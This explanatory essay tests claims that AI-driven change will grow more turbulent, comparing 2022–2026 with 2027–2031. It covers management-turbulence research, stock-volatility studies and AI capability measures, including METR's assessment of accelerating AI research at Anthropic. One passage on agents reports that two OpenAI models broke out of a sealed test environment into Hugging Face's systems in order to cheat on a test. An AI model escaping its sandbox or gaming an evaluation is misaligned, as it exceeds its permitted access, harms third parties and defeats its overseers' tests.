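# Will AI-driven change in 2027–2031 be more turbulent than in 2022–2026, and what would show it?

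## The claim and the two periods compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or reading X-rays. Until late 2022, most people used it only inside other products, such as search engines and spam filters. Then the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language, and within four years politicians, employers and the heads of AI companies were discussing AI as a cause of upheaval. Many of them expect the next few years to be more turbulent than the last few, but few say what they mean by that or what would change their minds.

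One way to test the claim that AI-driven change will become more turbulent is to compare two five-year periods, a baseline covering the calendar years 2022 to 2026 and a test period covering 2027 to 2031. Turbulence here means change that is fast, uneven, hard to predict and spread over several areas at once. It is not obvious which period will be more turbulent, mostly because the baseline was so eventful. The claim will have failed if the test period is only as turbulent as the baseline, even though people will probably still call it extraordinary.

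### Bill Gates's version of the claim

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made one of the strongest versions of the claim on 26 August 2026. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on his website, Gates (2026) wrote that "the turbulent AI era is here" and called for a plan to deal with it. Newspapers focused on his prediction that, even if all goes well, the transition will be "one of the most turbulent times in human history". Hindustan Times quoted the full sentence in *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI*.

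In the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed, Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, recalled that the American move from farm work to office work took several generations and created new jobs that required human thinking, whereas AI may replace the thinking. He argues that competition will spread automation, because a company that automates can cut its prices, its rivals must then follow or lose customers, and start-ups will automate if established firms hold back. Gates expects the largest break when AI does a job almost without error, because employers will no longer need a person to check the output and can save money by removing the checker.

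Gates's concerns extend beyond jobs. In a September interview with NPR, *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the chance that AI systems end up controlled by bad people or by nobody. He also gave a reason to expect governments to cope badly. The American state funded the research behind rockets and nuclear weapons and so employed people who understood them, whereas private companies built modern AI, and Washington is "playing catch-up". His foundation announced more than $1 billion for access to AI tools on the day of that interview, but he told Axios, in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that on the present course he sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

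In October, Gates also estimated how long the change would take, telling the Decoder podcast that there would be a "20-year transition period" with winners, losers and much disruption (The Express Tribune, *Bill Gates warns of 20 years of turmoil from artificial intelligence*, 2026). Technical progress or a decision to slow development could shorten or lengthen that period.

Gates's forecast is hard to score. He doesn't say how he would measure turbulence or which earlier periods he is comparing, and "human history" includes the Black Death and two world wars. The closest he comes to a benchmark in the Il Foglio extracts is the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached about 25 per cent. He concedes that AI may not push unemployment that high, but argues that the lost jobs won't come back with the next upswing. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*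 (Pringle, 2026) also notes that the essay cites no specific example of the technical advances that worry Gates.

His own views have also changed considerably. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he thought artificial general intelligence, meaning software able to learn any task or subject, might be ten years away or a hundred. That July, another Fortune (2023) article reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. Such a large change of mind by a well-connected insider suggests that the baseline period surprised informed people, but it is weaker evidence about what comes next.

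The five-year comparison is therefore narrower than the question Gates raised and would not settle it. If his twenty years began in 2026, the test period covers only the first quarter of them, and a calm 2027–2031 could precede a turbulent 2035. Some of his expectations can still be checked by 2031. For example, he wrote that by the end of the decade capable robots will begin to compete with people for certain physical jobs, such as those in construction and hospitality.

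### Why whole calendar years

Labour surveys, company accounts and many incident counts come out by year, so using calendar years lets us follow one indicator (a quantity measured the same way in both periods) across all ten years without piecing together different data. Whole years also even out seasonal patterns, such as firms hiring more at some times of year and parliaments passing many laws just before a recess.

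The stronger reason is that fixed dates stop anyone from choosing a window to suit the result. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. If the baseline started the next day, the public would have had chatbots throughout it, and later change would look smaller by comparison. Starting on 1 January 2022 puts eleven of the baseline's sixty months before ChatGPT. Those months lower the baseline for indicators such as the share of firms that use AI, which makes it somewhat easier for the test period to exceed it. They raise the baseline for indicators such as inflation, because prices rose sharply in 2022. Neither bias invalidates the comparison, but both matter when a result is close to the threshold.

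The baseline is also not quite over. Figures for late 2026 will arrive during 2027, and some agencies will revise them after that.

### What happened between 2022 and 2026

The program at the core of a product like ChatGPT is a model, which is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers using enormous quantities of text until the model predicts text well. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it would be far from the frontier now. ChatGPT's release set off what Fortune called a gold rush. The magazine described ChatGPT as the fastest application ever to reach a million users, and Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI within two months of the launch.

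Researchers track such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. This lets them compare two models, or the same company's models a year apart, on the same tasks. Gates used an informal benchmark before ChatGPT came out, when he challenged OpenAI to produce a model that could earn a top score on the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students. He expected the work to take two or three years, but according to CNBC, OpenAI needed a few months. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions, not whether anybody uses it for that purpose. Capability and use moved at quite different speeds in these years.

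In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. Earlier chatbots started answering immediately, whereas a reasoning model first writes out a long series of intermediate steps, in which it can try one approach, drop it and try another. Developers train it by rewarding the steps that lead to correct answers. Companies could now improve results by letting a model work longer on a problem, as well as by building a bigger model. Competitors released their own reasoning models within months, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 that anyone could download.

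Agents came next. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops it. A person normally decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent may act without anyone checking. Programmers took up coding agents in large numbers during 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Pringle recounts, they did it to cheat on the test that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". The chatbots of early 2023 could not have done this because they could only produce text.

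Shocks unrelated to AI also occurred in 2022–2026. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised energy and grain prices worldwide. US consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent that June, the highest rate in about forty years, and euro area inflation passed 10 per cent in the autumn. Central banks responded by raising interest rates steeply. The World Health Organization did not declare the COVID-19 emergency over until May 2023, and offices, schools and supply chains were still adjusting well after that. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs on almost all its trading partners and suspended most of the higher rates a week later.

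These events raise the baseline on any indicator that combines the effects of AI with those of other causes, such as unemployment or the volume of emergency legislation. An unusually bad period also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the bad luck that made it unusual seldom repeats in full. The test period could therefore be calmer overall even if AI disrupted more lives than before.

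### Faster, more disorderly, and because of AI

People who say the coming years will be more turbulent often combine three claims: that change will speed up, that it will be harder to live with, and that AI will be the reason. Each claim can be true without the others.

The most common claim is about speed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel said that every technological revolution, from the railways to the cloud, has gone from discovery to wide use faster than the one before. He pointed to the largest cloud companies, which within about three years were planning to spend $500 billion on equipment and buildings in a single year. He may well be right, but change can be fast without being disorderly. For decades chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pace of change few industries have ever matched, and the companies involved planned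 their products around that schedule.

A forecaster also has to decide, before the data arrive, whether "faster" refers to the amount added or the growth rate. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year through both periods. It reaches 32 by the end of 2026 and 1,024 by the end of 2031, so it increases by 31 in the baseline period and by 992 in the test period. The amount added is 32 times as large in the test period, even though the growth rate is the same.

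Disorder does not require new technology. The tariff reversal of April 2025, for example, upended importers' plans within days. A period is disorderly when changes come unevenly, people fail to foresee them, and several at once hit institutions that have no spare capacity. The disorder of 2022–2026 may be hard to exceed, because ChatGPT caught nearly everyone unprepared, while the next big advance will reach a public that has heard warnings for years. But people can expect trouble without being ready for it, and Gates complains that the expectation has produced no preparation.

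If AI is a normal technology that spreads as earlier general-purpose technologies did, rapid progress in the laboratory could reach daily life at a pace people can absorb, which is another reason to doubt that it must end in disorder. Many sectors can use general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time and bring their full benefits only after users have invented new products and ways of working around them. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electricity. Gates has ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, PC Gamer reported, and economists would class several of those as general-purpose technologies. He disagrees about the pace, however, and expects AI to affect law, customer service, software and manufacturing within about ten years, according to Hindustan Times.

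The claim about cause is the easiest to take for granted. A reader can accept the turbulence Gates describes and still doubt his explanation, as Serious Insights does in the title of its commentary, *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence*. For example, Gates points out that employment has fallen among young workers in the fields most open to automation but held up among their older colleagues, and he reads this as an early effect of generative AI. He may be right, but interest rates rose steeply in the same months that ChatGPT spread, and when borrowing becomes expensive, firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which also hits young workers first. Separating the effects of AI and interest rates requires a comparison with similar workers or firms that were exposed to only one of them.

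Gates claims that AI will cause turbulence, in the sense of disorder. Most of his argument is about the speed and breadth of change, but his conclusion also depends on his judgement that governments and communities are not preparing for it. "I'd say neither party is very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this," he told Axios, speaking of American politics. He was describing the summer of 2026, and people could make this premise false before 2031 more easily than any other in his argument.

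## What turbulence means, and how earlier claims of it were tested

Gates chose a word that management researchers had been arguing over for sixty years. Emery and Trist (1965) gave it a technical meaning in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*. They had watched able managers lose control in markets they thought they knew, and they looked for the cause in how outside events affect one another, regardless of what the organization does.

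### Emery and Trist's four environments

Their main case was a British food company that held about 65 per cent of the market for a canned vegetable. It spent several million pounds on an automated factory that could only make long runs of that product. Its managers failed to see that separate events were becoming connected. During construction, the government lifted the last post-war controls on steel strip and tin, so cans became cheap. Small firms started canning imported fruit and wanted work for their machines in winter. Growers supplying the new frozen-food trade had crops that were unfit for freezing but good enough to can, and supermarkets wanted cheap goods to sell under their own names. The small firms canned these crops for the supermarkets and within three years had taken more than half the market.

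Emery and Trist sorted environments by how closely such events are connected. In the simplest kind, the placid, randomized environment, good and bad things are scattered at random and hardly change. An organization's best strategy is to make the most of whatever is nearby. In a placid, clustered environment, good and bad things occur together in patterns, so one can be a sign of another. Planning therefore becomes useful, and organizations grow larger and more centralized in order to plan.

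A disturbed-reactive environment contains several similar organizations that all want the same position. Each has to work out what its rivals will do, knowing that they are doing the same. A market with a few large sellers is an example.

In a turbulent field, change also comes from outside the contest between rivals. Emery and Trist wrote that "the 'ground' is in motion" and named three causes. Some organizations have grown so large that their combined actions set off processes nobody intended, as soldiers marching in step can shake a bridge. Business has become entangled with legislation and regulation. Firms that compete through research also produce constant change. The effects of an action need not fade with distance, and may grow or die out at any point as they spread. In a disturbed-reactive environment, a company can watch its competitors, but in a turbulent field its troubles may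 come from people it has never dealt with.

Real organizations face a mixture of all four kinds of environment, so turbulence is a matter of degree. But Emery and Trist worked from case histories and offered no scale for measuring it. Fifteen years later, Emery (1980) remarked in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the label "turbulent" had caught the eye, "if not much more".

### From a description to four measurements

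Their description points to four measurable properties. Speed is how much an indicator changes in a year. Unevenness is how much those changes differ in size from year to year, or between groups in the same year. Unpredictability is the gap between forecasts and outcomes. Co-movement is the tendency of several indicators to shift at the same time, as the cannery's suppliers, rivals and customers did. Emery and Trist mainly emphasize uncertainty and the connections between events. Speed matters in their account mostly because it leaves less time to trace those connections.

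Suppose a city counts its electric buses, completed court cases and hospital surgeries, and sets each count at 100 in the starting year. All the figures are invented.

| Year | Electric buses | Court cases | Hospital operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 140 | 101 | 102 |
| 2 | 196 | 93 | 95 |
| 3 | 274 | 95 | 96 |
| 4 | 384 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 538 | 102 | 101 |

The bus fleet grows by 40 per cent every year. A planner who assumes that next year's growth will equal this year's is right each time, and can order chargers and start training drivers well ahead. Applied to the courts, the same rule is wrong by about 6 percentage points a year on average, although they completed only 2 per cent more cases at the end than at the start. The court and hospital figures also fall together in the second year, perhaps because the same company runs their computers. Growth in the bus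 fleet is therefore fast but not turbulent, while change in the courts and hospitals has the three properties other than speed.

### Has every generation said this?

The management scholar Mintzberg argued in *That's not “turbulence,” Chicken Little, it's really opportunity* (1994) that calling an environment permanently turbulent is as silly as calling it permanently stable, because some things are always changing while others stay put. He made the same objection that year in his book *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning*. "We glorify ourselves by describing our own times as turbulent," he wrote, arguing that planners in each decade call their own time turbulent and the previous one stable, although their predecessors had called that one turbulent too.

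*Same as It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) collects claims about rapid change from earlier decades. In the 1930s Elton Mayo, a professor of industrial relations, warned of the "vastly accelerated speed of change" that science had brought. A writer on technology management wrote in 1958 that people were living in "a time of accelerating change", and two organization theorists found change overwhelming in 1973. Emery and Trist's paper also opens by asserting that organizational environments are changing at an increasing rate, and adds that the point scarcely needs labouring.

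The best-known earlier claim of turbulence is Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes and argued that most of the goods people used every day had appeared in the latest one. His title refers to the distress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. His claim is largely about speed, and researchers can check parts of it, for instance against the long record of occupational churn (the share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn one year's mix of jobs into another's).

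Mintzberg attributed the turbulence to the observer's perception. McNamara and his co-authors suggest that hindsight bias could produce this perception. Once people know how a chain of events ended, they tend to think it was predictable all along, so the past looks orderly beside a future whose outcome nobody knows yet. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that change is getting more turbulent, but a claim that people repeat every decade may still be true in some decades. Finding out which ones requires a data series that covers both the supposedly calm years and the supposedly turbulent ones.

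### Did business competition become less stable?

In 1994 the strategy scholar Richard D'Aveni argued that markets had entered "hypercompetition", in which, as Lindskov (2021) summarizes it, aggressive newcomers wear down established firms so fast that no competitive advantage lasts. Many management scholars accepted his argument. McNamara and colleagues made the claim testable by asking what would happen to profits if firms had to make big decisions more often.

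They imagined 100 businesses, each with an 80 per cent chance of keeping its performance steady whenever it makes a major investment. If each business makes one such investment every five years, 64 of them (100 × 0.8²) are still steady after ten years. If each makes one every year, only about 11 (100 × 0.8¹⁰) are. To keep 64 steady with yearly investments, the chance of staying steady after each one would have to rise from 80 to nearly 96 per cent. So unless managers became far better at deciding, hypercompetition should show up in company accounts.

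McNamara and colleagues looked for that mark in a database of US listed companies, broken down by line of business, for 1978 to 1997. After removing very small units and other unsuitable records, they had 114,191 yearly observations of return on assets (profit as a share of what the business owns). For each of 17 overlapping four-year windows, they split the variation in returns into an unstable part and a stable part, which was due to lasting differences between industries, parent companies and business units. The stable part fell from 71.3 per cent of the variation in 1978–81 to 63.7 per cent in 1985–88, then recovered to about 68 per cent in the 1990s.

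Their other tests gave similar results. About two-thirds of an unusually high or low return carried over into the next year. That fraction dipped in the mid-to-late 1980s and then recovered, whereas under hypercompetition it should have declined steadily. The share of business units leaving their industry each year was 6 per cent in 1978 and about 15 per cent in the mid-to-late 1980s, fell in the early 1990s, and was back at 15 per cent in 1997. McNamara and colleagues concluded that markets in the late 1990s were about as stable as in the late 1970s, and guessed that deregulation and freer trade had caused a temporary disturbance in between. They also noted that anyone who studied only 1978–88 would have found a steady rise in instability, and that much of the writing on hypercompetition relied on data ending in the 1980s or early 1990s.

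D'Aveni could still be right if markets became more turbulent but firms learned to cope, which would have kept profits stable. McNamara and colleagues think this is unlikely because large organizations change slowly, but they did not test it.

Wiggins and Ruefli (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *Schumpeter's ghost*. They tracked two large samples of firms to see how long competitive advantages lasted. They found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain, and that this extended well beyond high technology and manufacturing. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages.

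McNamara and colleagues averaged over all business units, while Wiggins and Ruefli studied sustained advantage, which concerns the firms at the top. Ruefli and Wiggins's earlier *Technical note* described a way to identify such firms by repeatedly applying a statistical test that sorts firms into distinct performance levels, without the researcher fixing the number of levels in advance. Leaders could well have started losing their lead sooner while the average business changed little. Vaaler and McNamara (2006) found a similar pattern in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?* Competition in technology-intensive industries may have changed little since the late 1970s, except among very high performers, where it became more dynamic.

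In the published version, Vaaler and McNamara (2010) counted four studies that had tested the trend across many industries and several years. Two supported it and two did not. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2020) later found that unusual profits lasted as long as ever and that industry instability had changed only in the 1980s, though firms had become slightly less likely to survive. These results favour McNamara and colleagues' view of the average firm, but they don't settle the question about leaders.

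### Did share prices become more volatile?

Finance offers a better record, because exchanges produce prices every trading day. In 2001 Campbell, Lettau and colleagues, in *Have Individual Stocks Become More Volatile?*, examined daily returns on US shares from July 1962 to December 1997. They split each share's return into the return of the whole market, the amount by which its industry differed from the market, and the amount by which the firm differed from its industry. Averaged over all firms, weighted by market value, the overlaps between these parts cancel out, which leaves

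total variance = market variance + industry variance + firm variance,

where variance is the average squared distance of returns from their mean. Nobody has to estimate separately how strongly each firm responds to the market.

The US stock market as a whole had not become more volatile. Its annual standard deviation, the square root of the variance, averaged 11 per cent in 1990–97, against 14 per cent in the 1970s and 16 per cent in the 1980s. Firm variance, however, had more than doubled since 1962 and had grown from 65 to 76 per cent of the total. Campbell and colleagues checked that this did not depend on the crash of October 1987 or on using daily rather than weekly or monthly returns. By 1997, the fortunes of single firms were more turbulent, but the market as a whole was less so because shares had become less correlated with one another.

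The size of the increase depended heavily on how firms were weighted. When Campbell and colleagues weighted firms equally instead of by market value, the estimated firm variance in 1997 was about 30 times its 1962 level. Thousands of small companies had joined the exchanges in between, and small companies' share prices tend to be more volatile.

The rise later reversed, and *The Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle* (Brandt, Brav and colleagues, 2010) showed that by 2003 firm-level volatility had fallen back to its level before the 1990s. Both the rise and the fall were concentrated in low-priced shares that small private investors tended to own, so Brandt and colleagues described them as an episode rather than a trend. Bekaert, Hodrick and Zhang (2012) found no significant trend in other developed countries or in the full US data. The working version of their study, *Aggregate Idiosyncratic Volatility*,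 treats firm-level volatility as having no trend but occasionally entering short periods in which it varies much more.

Campbell, Lettau and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Equity Risk Two Decades Later*, replied with data from 1926 to 2021. They stood by the rise they had measured but said they had never expected it to continue indefinitely, because a linear upward trend would eventually imply absurd levels of risk. Their longer series shows extreme volatility in the Great Depression, so Elton Mayo's contemporaries had good reason to feel unsettled. It also shows new spikes in the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020–21. Firm-level volatility has averaged 28 per cent a year since 1997, only slightly above the 26 per cent of the original period. Market volatility, which had shown no trend, rose from 12 to 18 per cent. Shares also began moving together again, and the market's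 contribution to total variance rose from a low of 10 per cent in the late 1990s to around 30 per cent in the latest data.

### Choosing the measure and the window

The choice between raw figures and logarithms can reverse a ranking of instability. To measure instability within industries, McNamara and colleagues fitted a straight line to each industry's sales, investment and assets over five years and recorded how far the figures deviated from it, relative to their average. This is a sensible way to keep steady growth from counting as disorder, but it works only when growth adds about the same amount each year. In the invented city, the perfectly predictable buses grow by 40 per cent a year, so their figures follow a curve and they score nearly four times as high as the courts. Taking logarithms first turns constant percentage growth into a straight line, and the buses then score almost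 zero. Several AI indicators grow by percentages, so forecasters also need to choose between the two methods in advance.

The effect of where the window ends is harder to guard against. A researcher in 1988 could see business instability rising, and one in 1997 could see the same in individual shares. Both would have been right about the past but wrong to expect the rise to continue. Anyone looking at AI indicators at the end of 2026 is in a similar position, because many of them have risen throughout the baseline period and nobody yet knows what will follow.

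A temporary burst of disorder, beginning in 2028 and ending by 2033, could still make 2027–2031 more turbulent than 2022–2026, just as small technology shares were volatile in the late 1990s whether or not that volatility lasted. Five years is too short a period to distinguish such a burst from the start of a turbulent era, so the comparison also needs earlier reference periods.

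## How fast AI capability changes

Because of benchmarks, capability is the most regularly measured part of AI-driven change. In the baseline period, 2022–2026, some of its growth was fast but predictable, and some was less predictable. In November 2026, outside investigators concluded that the pace at one leading laboratory had roughly doubled within a year.

### What makes models more capable

Developers improve AI models by using more computing power and by researching better methods. Training compute is the number of calculations used to adjust a model's numbers. Bigger training runs have so far produced better models fairly consistently, so developers can improve models by spending more, and they have had more money each year. According to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold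 in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If revenue keeps growing like this, compute could grow even faster, but it could also stall because chip factories and power stations take years to build and investors may lose patience.

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. A large recent example is reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. A developer that spends 1 per cent of its compute budget on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold at little extra cost, but one that already spends half needs a bigger budget to keep scaling it. Someone may find another such method before 2031, but no one can predict when.

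AI models now do part of the research work that used to depend on how many skilled people a laboratory could hire. Managers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, though the company conceded that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

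Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 30 per cent faster, but the next doubling takes 20 per cent more work because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes about 8 per cent less time than the one before (1.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.92). If research instead gets 20 per cent faster and the work grows by 30 per cent, each doubling takes about 8 per cent longer. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal version of this problem in July 2026 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

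### Two measures of the baseline

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a harder new one tie the two together, so the index can keep rising after the best models have mastered the old one. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores matter.

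Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give capability scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for the full o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch dates the speed-up to April 2024. Since then the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

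From GPT-4 to Astra, however, the average is only about 12 points a year, because it includes the slow start. If the index merely kept rising at its present rate, the average for 2027–2031 would therefore be about a quarter higher than the baseline average. Showing that capability is still speeding up requires comparing the 2027–2031 rate with the rate since 2024.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs each model on the same set. It then fits an S-shaped curve like Epoch's, using the logarithm of the human time instead of difficulty, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February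 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Doubling every 89 days would mean 17-fold growth a year, well above tenfold. Both sources support an acceleration, but two years of data give only a rough estimate of its size.

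If progress is steady, the ECI rises by the same number of points each year, and the time horizon doubles the same number of times each year. Only the time horizon therefore needs to be converted to logarithms before measuring how uneven progress is.

### Where METR's tasks ran out

In the spring of 2026 METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to test AI models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that its current tasks can't support reliable estimates above that length. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent, and to find it METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model completes nearly every task, a few results can move the estimate by many hours.

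METR can write longer tasks, but new tasks also change the figures for old models. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its task set to version 1.1, the estimated horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, while that for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57. This cut the estimated doubling time between those two models from about five and a half months to about four. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

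So nobody will be able to compare a 2029 figure from new tasks with a 2025 figure from old ones unless METR also runs some models from 2025 and 2026 on the new tasks. METR would have to do this while the companies still offer those models.

Measuring the time horizon will also become expensive. Even if the horizon doubled only every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a full working year, during 2028. METR would then need to pay an expert for a year to time a single task. The ECI is therefore the safer main indicator for comparing the two periods, with the time horizon as a check on it for the years up to early 2026.

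### The size and spacing of records

Progress can be very uneven even when the trend line is smooth. One way to measure this is to list each record-setting model, its gain over the previous record, and how long that record had stood. Perfectly smooth progress would bring equal gains at equal intervals. The table below lists these values for METR's figures before the March 2026 correction, with gains in doublings.

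| Record-setting model | Released | 50% time horizon | Gain, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1.14 |

The horizon doubled twice in six months, almost exactly as the 89-day trend implies. But more than half of the gain came from Opus 4.6, and the other three new records came within about a month, after three months without any. At the start of the series, the record hardly moved for a year. GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of March 2024 all had horizons of about 4 minutes.

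The step to Opus 4.6 is the least certain, because that model was close to the limit of METR's tasks. The number of records depends on which models METR chooses to test. Epoch scores more models, so its index would be a better source for the same table in 2027–2031.

A single large step can also look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, partly from private benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch's. In April 2026 it checked whether its models had begun to improve faster. When it placed the change of pace at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase. When it placed the change at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.3-fold increase. Mythos Preview had scored so far above earlier models that the estimate depended on which model Anthropic chose as the start of the faster growth.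 Anthropic attributed that jump to human research rather than AI assistance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the old trend.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then got access to data that could help distinguish a jump from an acceleration. It examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents, and counts of code from several teams. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of data that it considered too sensitive.

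METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

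Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the underlying rate had not changed. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

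METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, these figures imply that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The models mostly assist researchers. METR understands that they can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but staff described early signs that this might change.

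The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low because some growth rates rose recently and further automation may add to the speed-up.

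Outsiders can't easily judge between these possibilities. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. In a reply printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, though *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that it based this on what it expected from future models.

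In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Later assessments may be easier to check. Since October, six METR employees have had access like that of Anthropic's own staff, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

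METR's result concerns one company, Anthropic, while Epoch's index covers the best models from all developers and was still rising in September 2026 at about the rate it had kept since 2024. Both findings can be right, for example if Anthropic was catching up with competitors or if the fastest gains were in models it had not released. If the second explanation is right, those gains should appear in Epoch's index once the models or their successors are released.

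### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a doubling. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey in May for its sample size and question framing.

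Counting code avoids the problem of self-reporting, but more code does not necessarily mean proportionally more research output. In a personal analysis, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that an eightfold rise in code implies that each researcher's total output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though he notes that some colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). For illustration, economists commonly assume that output is the product of its inputs, each raised to the power of its share. If coding's share is one third and other work's is two thirds, eight times as much code doubles output if other work stays the same (8^(1/3) = 2). The gain is smaller if the models write longer code for the same job.

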